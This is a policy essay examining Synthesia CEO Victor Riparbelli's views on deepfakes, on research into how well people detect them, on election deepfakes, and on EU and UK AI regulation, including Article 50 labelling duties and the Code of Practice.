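Researchers have also found that people struggle to spot deepfakes. In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) showed 210 people 16 videos, some real and some deepfakes. Participants were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they overestimated their own ability. Neither a message about the dangers of deepfakes nor a payment for correct answers improved their accuracy. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and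 found an average accuracy of 55.5%, too close to chance to rule out guessing. Help such as training with feedback or support from AI raised accuracy to about 65%.

Media literacy lessons can work better when they teach people to judge the source. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (2020), Guess and colleagues gave people short tips on spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5% among Americans and 17.5% among highly educated Indians, but had no clear effect in a mostly rural part of India.

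None of these experiments tested Riparbelli's claim directly. To do that, researchers would have to give AI video tools to randomly chosen workers and check, months later, whether they recognised harmful fakes better than their colleagues did. Workers who used the tools might learn to be more careful about sources. They seem less likely to learn lasting visual clues, because companies like Synthesia keep removing those clues. In December 2024 Riparbelli expected that within a year his avatar could send his girlfriend a love letter she would believe was from him. Even Hany Farid, a leading expert in digital forensics, has begun to doubt his own abilities, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026).

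### What happened in 2024 and 2026

Many people expected deepfakes to disrupt the 2024 elections. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, told Carnegie Council (2024) that he had seen similar headlines in 2018. By September, political deepfakes in India and Slovakia had done less damage than some had anticipated, according to TIME's 2024 profile of Riparbelli.

Later reviews mostly agreed. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 cases from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns, for instance, had used AI to translate speeches. They argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. They also cited a count of misinformation about the US election in which simple edits, or "cheap fakes", outnumbered AI content seven to one, which fits what Riparbelli said in 2019. In *AI-Enabled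 Influence Operations*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Stockwell and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the US result, but warned that there was too little data to be sure. Riparbelli would expect voters to have adapted to deepfakes, but the 2024 elections do not prove that they had, because they may simply have seen few good ones.

AI adverts were far more common in the US midterms of November 2026 than in 2024. Spending on promoting them was over 3,000 times as high, and about 90% of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to a count from Poynter in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026). A smaller sample suggests that most viewers were not told that AI was involved. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with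 AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). Some of the videos only used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

The spending shows that campaigns found AI useful, perhaps because it was cheap and quick, but not that the adverts changed votes. Political advertising generally changes few votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) drew on 49 field experiments and put the average persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising in US general elections at zero. AI adverts could be an exception, particularly if viewers believe that a fabricated speech is real. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning voters to see the same advert with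 or without the fabricated scenes, then comparing their choices.

Much of the AI video in the midterms came from established political groups that paid openly to promote it, whereas Riparbelli usually describes a threat from "bad actors" who misuse the technology. Voters would have learned little from a C2PA record about who was behind such an advert, but they could have learned that AI had made it, if the campaign's software attached the record and the platform displayed it.

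## Regulating harms instead of technology: his views on EU and UK law

Provenance records help only if companies attach them. EU law now requires firms like Synthesia to mark AI-generated video so that software can recognise it. Synthesia supports that rule, but Riparbelli has argued since at least 2023 that legislators should target harms such as fraud and harassment instead of particular algorithms or model sizes, an approach policy writers call outcome-based regulation.

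### What he wants from the law

Riparbelli told Intercom in early 2024 that he was "actually pro-regulation", and part of his reason was commercial. He said that "no content moderation is a fantastic growth strategy" for a company that deals in images, video or text. Without rules, firms may therefore compete by dropping their safeguards. Synthesia turns away some paying customers, and would lose less by doing so if the law made its rivals do the same.

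He doesn't think legislators need to create many new crimes, because fraud and impersonation by fake email were illegal before AI. In an October 2023 essay for Synthesia, he says they should close the gaps in existing law and make it easier to enforce, because an American victim of online harassment, for example, may need a lot of money and stamina to bring a case. He also says legislators should consider harsher penalties for people who use AI to fake harmful images, and companies should take reasonable steps against misuse.

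The essay leaves open whether the law should force companies to take those steps. His remarks to Intercom suggest that it should.

The harsher penalties fit badly with the rest of the essay. Riparbelli argues that nobody can say clearly where AI editing begins, then recommends extra punishment for using "advanced AI manipulation", which a court would have to define. The court would also have to punish an AI fake that made a politician look drunk more severely than slowed-down footage that fooled as many people. He compares the idea to hate crime, but there the extra penalty reflects a worse motive, whereas AI is only a tool. A penalty based on scale would avoid most of these problems, because a judge can count victims without knowing which software the offender used. His interviewer, Intercom's co-founder Des Traynor, suggested roughly this when he said someone who commits fraud ten times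 as fast should go to jail for ten times as long.

### Model-size thresholds

Riparbelli told Intercom that focusing on model sizes was "just a waste of time". He cited a US executive order that, as he remembered it, put developers through "an approval process" if they trained models above a certain size.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

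The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, but models above it don't need approval either. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can dispute this classification. The Commission can also apply it to models trained with less compute, or change the threshold.

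Riparbelli predicted that within six months of any such rule, someone would train a model a tenth of the size and twice as powerful. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate a tenfold reduction takes a little over two years, so he exaggerated the speed. But a fixed threshold still goes out of date, which is why the Commission needs the power to change it.

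A bigger problem with his argument is that the thresholds are not meant for harms like fraud. In *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) list cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control as the dangers that the EU's model tests address, and say that only about ten companies worldwide build models capable enough to fall under these rules. Police can usually wait until someone attempts a fraud, but waiting would be reckless with a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Computing power is one of the few things a regulator can measure before anyone uses the model. A compute threshold is close to useless against deepfakes, because a face-swapping program needs far less computing power than these models. Riparbelli is therefore right about his own industry, but he generalised from it to all of AI.

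### When punishment comes too late

Even for deepfakes, punishing people afterwards has limits. The police have to find the offender first. After the Venezuelan propaganda campaign of 2023, Synthesia could ban the account, but a local fact-checker still couldn't establish who had organised it. Harsher sentences do little when offenders are rarely caught. If the police catch one in a hundred, doubling a two-year sentence raises the average punishment per offence from about one week to two. Some harm is also permanent. A court can jail someone for a fake released the night before a vote, but it will rarely order a new election, and a sexual deepfake can keep circulating long after its maker's conviction.

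Riparbelli's call for reasonable safeguards partly answers this objection. Identity checks make customers easier to trace, and moderation can block a video before it is made. The EU has since written a similar idea into law by banning AI systems that make non-consensual intimate material. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the ban covers purpose-built "nudification" apps. It also covers a general tool if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which can include filters, refusal training and systems for detecting abuse. The ban applies only to AI, but it targets a specific harm and can apply before anyone is harmed, so legislators evidently don't have to choose between regulating technology and regulating outcomes.

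This ban is also the closest EU law comes to the one Riparbelli described to Intercom, which would outlaw AI deepfakes but not visual effects. The Commission's original 2021 proposal, like the final Act, only required disclosure for deepfakes in general. He spoke of "suggestions", so he may have had another draft in mind. A separate 2024 EU directive also requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual fakes if that is likely to cause serious harm, whatever software the maker used.

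### A training video under Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act divides duties between the provider of an AI system and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If a bank in Frankfurt uses one of Synthesia's stock avatars to teach its staff how to spot money laundering, Synthesia is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The employee who typed the script has no separate duty, according to European Commission guidelines.

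Synthesia must add a mark to the video that software can read, and give people a way to check it. It can use provenance records, watermarks or other techniques, and it doesn't have to keep a full history of the file. In July 2026, Synthesia (2026) announced that eligible videos carried C2PA signals by default, which viewers could open from a menu in its own player. Signed downloads would follow "later this year". Until then, downloaded copies would not include the record, and companies often host their training videos elsewhere.

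The bank must tell viewers that AI made the video if it counts as a deep fake. Under the guidelines, deep fakes include realistic avatars of people who don't exist, if viewers could take the video for authentic. The bank could argue that its staff all know the presenter is an avatar, since the guidelines take the audience's expectations into account. But a new recruit might not know, and adding a label is easier than defending its absence. The label has to be visible or audible by the time people start watching, so the bank can't rely on Synthesia's hidden mark or a line in its terms of use. Synthesia provides labels that customers can add to every scene, but customers remain legally responsible for telling viewers.

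The Commission exempts internal business material from marking if it is strictly technical, its only audience is a limited group of professionals, and the company has safeguards to keep it inside the organisation. A course on money laundering probably isn't technical enough, and Synthesia's customers also use the same software for public marketing. In any case, the exemption covers only the provider's mark, not the deployer's label.

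If the bank chose an interactive avatar that answers questions, Synthesia would also have to make sure employees knew they were dealing with AI. A company that breaks any of these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two figures.

None of this is much of a burden for the bank. But if the bank filmed an actor reading the same script, that video would need no label, and under the test of intent in Riparbelli's essay there would be no reason to regulate either video.

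### The pause letter

In late June 2025, close to 30 European founders and investors asked the EU to pause the AI Act, which they called a "rushed ticking time bomb". Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish healthcare company Kry, drafted their letter. The first report, Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), named Synthesia's co-founder and chief operating officer, Steffen Tjerrild, as a signatory and did not mention Riparbelli. In mid-July, Sifted wrote that Riparbelli had "added his name". Both reports can be right, since the first listed only some signatories. Tjerrild's signature is better documented, but Riparbelli's comments that month leave little doubt that he agreed with the letter.

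Voica told Sifted that without "a harmonised baseline", each country would interpret and enforce the rules differently. He was objecting more to unfinished preparations than to having an AI law. Riparbelli was blunter. In his July interview with Sifted, he said Brexit might turn out to have saved the British economy because the UK "would not be following all these stupid regulations". He did not say which parts of the Act he meant. He described meeting a member of the European Parliament who arrived with a stack of papers and no laptop, and said the conversation was worse than giving grandparents tech support. He said he was "completely fine" with people wanting to regulate, but could not respect the opinions of those who didn't understand the subject.

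Brexit helps Synthesia less than he implied, because the Act applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. According to Synthesia, Riparbelli told G7 leaders in June 2026 that 95% of the companies in Germany's DAX 40 index used its platform.

More than 40 civil society groups opposed any delay to the AI Act in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published on 9 July. They wrote that companies wanted a pause partly because technical standards were late, but that industry was mainly responsible for this. They also warned that reopening the law would reduce legal certainty, which businesses say they want. Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, and Tamkivi, a venture capitalist, had argued in May that startups suffer more from ordinary bureaucracy. They wrote that founding a company in Estonia takes ten minutes online and costs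 about €200, while in Belgium it can take weeks and cost over €1,000 in notary fees.

Uuk and Tamkivi make a good case for keeping the rules on the largest models, which few startups will ever build. They say less about the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and those rules can affect quite small firms. Riparbelli partly agreed with their diagnosis. He told Sifted that constant negativity about tech companies was holding Europe back "more than anything", so he did not see the Act as the main problem.

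The EU's first answer was that there would be "no pause". A year later it delayed the high-risk rules, and the recitals of the amending regulation blame late standards, unprepared national authorities and a heavier burden than expected. The signatories had got a good part of what they asked for. The delay barely touched Article 50, however. The amendments came into force in late July 2026 and left these dates:

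| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Deployers must label deep fakes, interactive systems must identify themselves as AI, and newly launched generative systems must mark their output |
| 2 December 2026 | Generative systems already on the market before August must mark their output too, and the ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate material applies |
| 2027 and 2028 | The high-risk rules apply in stages |

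The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the four-month grace period covered only the machine-readable mark. Synthesia could use the grace period for its existing product, but the bank in Frankfurt had to label its new videos from August. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk systems were also delayed. This delay matters less to Synthesia, because an avatar that only presents a training course is not a high-risk system.

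### Backing the Code of Practice

The EU also drew up a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply with Article 50. Work on it began in September 2025, within about three months of the pause letter, and Synthesia took part in all three rounds of drafting. Synthesia's *Supporting the European Code of Practice on AI-generated content* (2026), by Voica, welcomed several changes in the final version, which treats business videos differently from social media content, is less demanding of startups on detection tools, and spreads responsibility across everyone from model developers to platforms.

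The company has given different accounts of when it signed. In a post on 12 June 2026, Voica announced "support" for the Code, which the Commission had published two days before, but didn't mention a signature. On 17 June, Riparbelli told the G7 lunch that "last week" Synthesia had become the first European company to sign. On 29 July, Voica wrote that the company was announcing "today" that it was among the first in the world to sign.

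The signing procedure probably explains the difference. Companies could submit a form from 10 June and had until 27 July to get onto the first public list, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Their signatures were conditional until the Commission and a board of member states had judged the Code adequate. Synthesia most likely signed in the second week of June and publicised its signature after that judgement. No known public record shows when it submitted the form, so Riparbelli's claim that it was the first European company to sign is hard to check. By 18 November the Code had 266 signatories, according to a list from the European Commission (2026).

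Synthesia signed only the section for providers. It is also a deployer, because it uses its own avatars in marketing, but unlike Getty Images and Lenovo, it has not signed the section on labelling deep fakes. This breaks no rule, though Synthesia must show in some other way that its own videos comply.

Riparbelli's support for the Code is better described as support for one part of the Act than as a reversal of his complaint about "stupid regulations". He had been calling for provenance since 2019, and Synthesia was already experimenting with C2PA when the Act was adopted. Signing also brought little extra burden. The Code adds no duties to those in the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, and companies that stay out can expect more questions from regulators. He has not publicly withdrawn his criticism of the rest of the law.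 At the G7 lunch he took credit for making the Code "workable", then asked the leaders to create conditions in which companies like his could grow.

He has changed his position in one respect, though he hasn't acknowledged it. By backing rules that depend on whether AI made the content, he accepts that the law can define AI-generated content well enough to regulate it, which he doubted in his essay.

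### The United Kingdom

Riparbelli had criticised the EU in similar terms a year before the pause letter. In August 2024, as Britain's new Labour government considered an AI law, he said in UKTN's *Why the UK must not make the EU’s AI ‘mistakes’* that he saw "a big group of politicians who don't know what they're talking about". He thought they were obsessed with their ideologies and about to make decisions that could hurt the EU for decades. He was judging the politicians more than arguing for what the UK should do instead.

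A more useful British example in his essay is his complaint that sharing altered nudes of someone was not a crime in the UK. He overlooked Scotland, where a 2016 Act already covered altered photographs, but the law in England and Wales did have this gap. Parliament closed much of it with the Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October 2023, 13 days after the date on the essay. The Act made it an offence to share an intimate image without consent, including one made or altered by computer. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the offence of creating such a fake of an adult, or asking someone else to create it. Ministers brought that offence into force in February 2026, after the Grok controversy.

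These laws are close to what Riparbelli asked for. They fill a gap in existing criminal law, and they apply equally to Photoshop and AI. Unlike his proposals, they add no extra penalty for using AI, and their basic test is consent instead of malice, although intending to cause distress makes the sharing offence more serious. Parliament's version seems better, because it also covers people who share a fake as a joke, and prosecutors can get a conviction without proving that the sharer meant to upset the victim.

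Britain has been slower with a general AI law. In July 2024 the government promised to legislate for developers of "the most powerful" models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Such a bill would need a way to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate, and Riparbelli would probably object to it because he opposes thresholds.

Riparbelli said in June 2026 that Synthesia had recently signed a memorandum of understanding with the government to help train 10 million British workers in AI over four years. The agreement is about skills, not safety rules, and he didn't say how many of the 10 million Synthesia would train or whether the government would pay for it.
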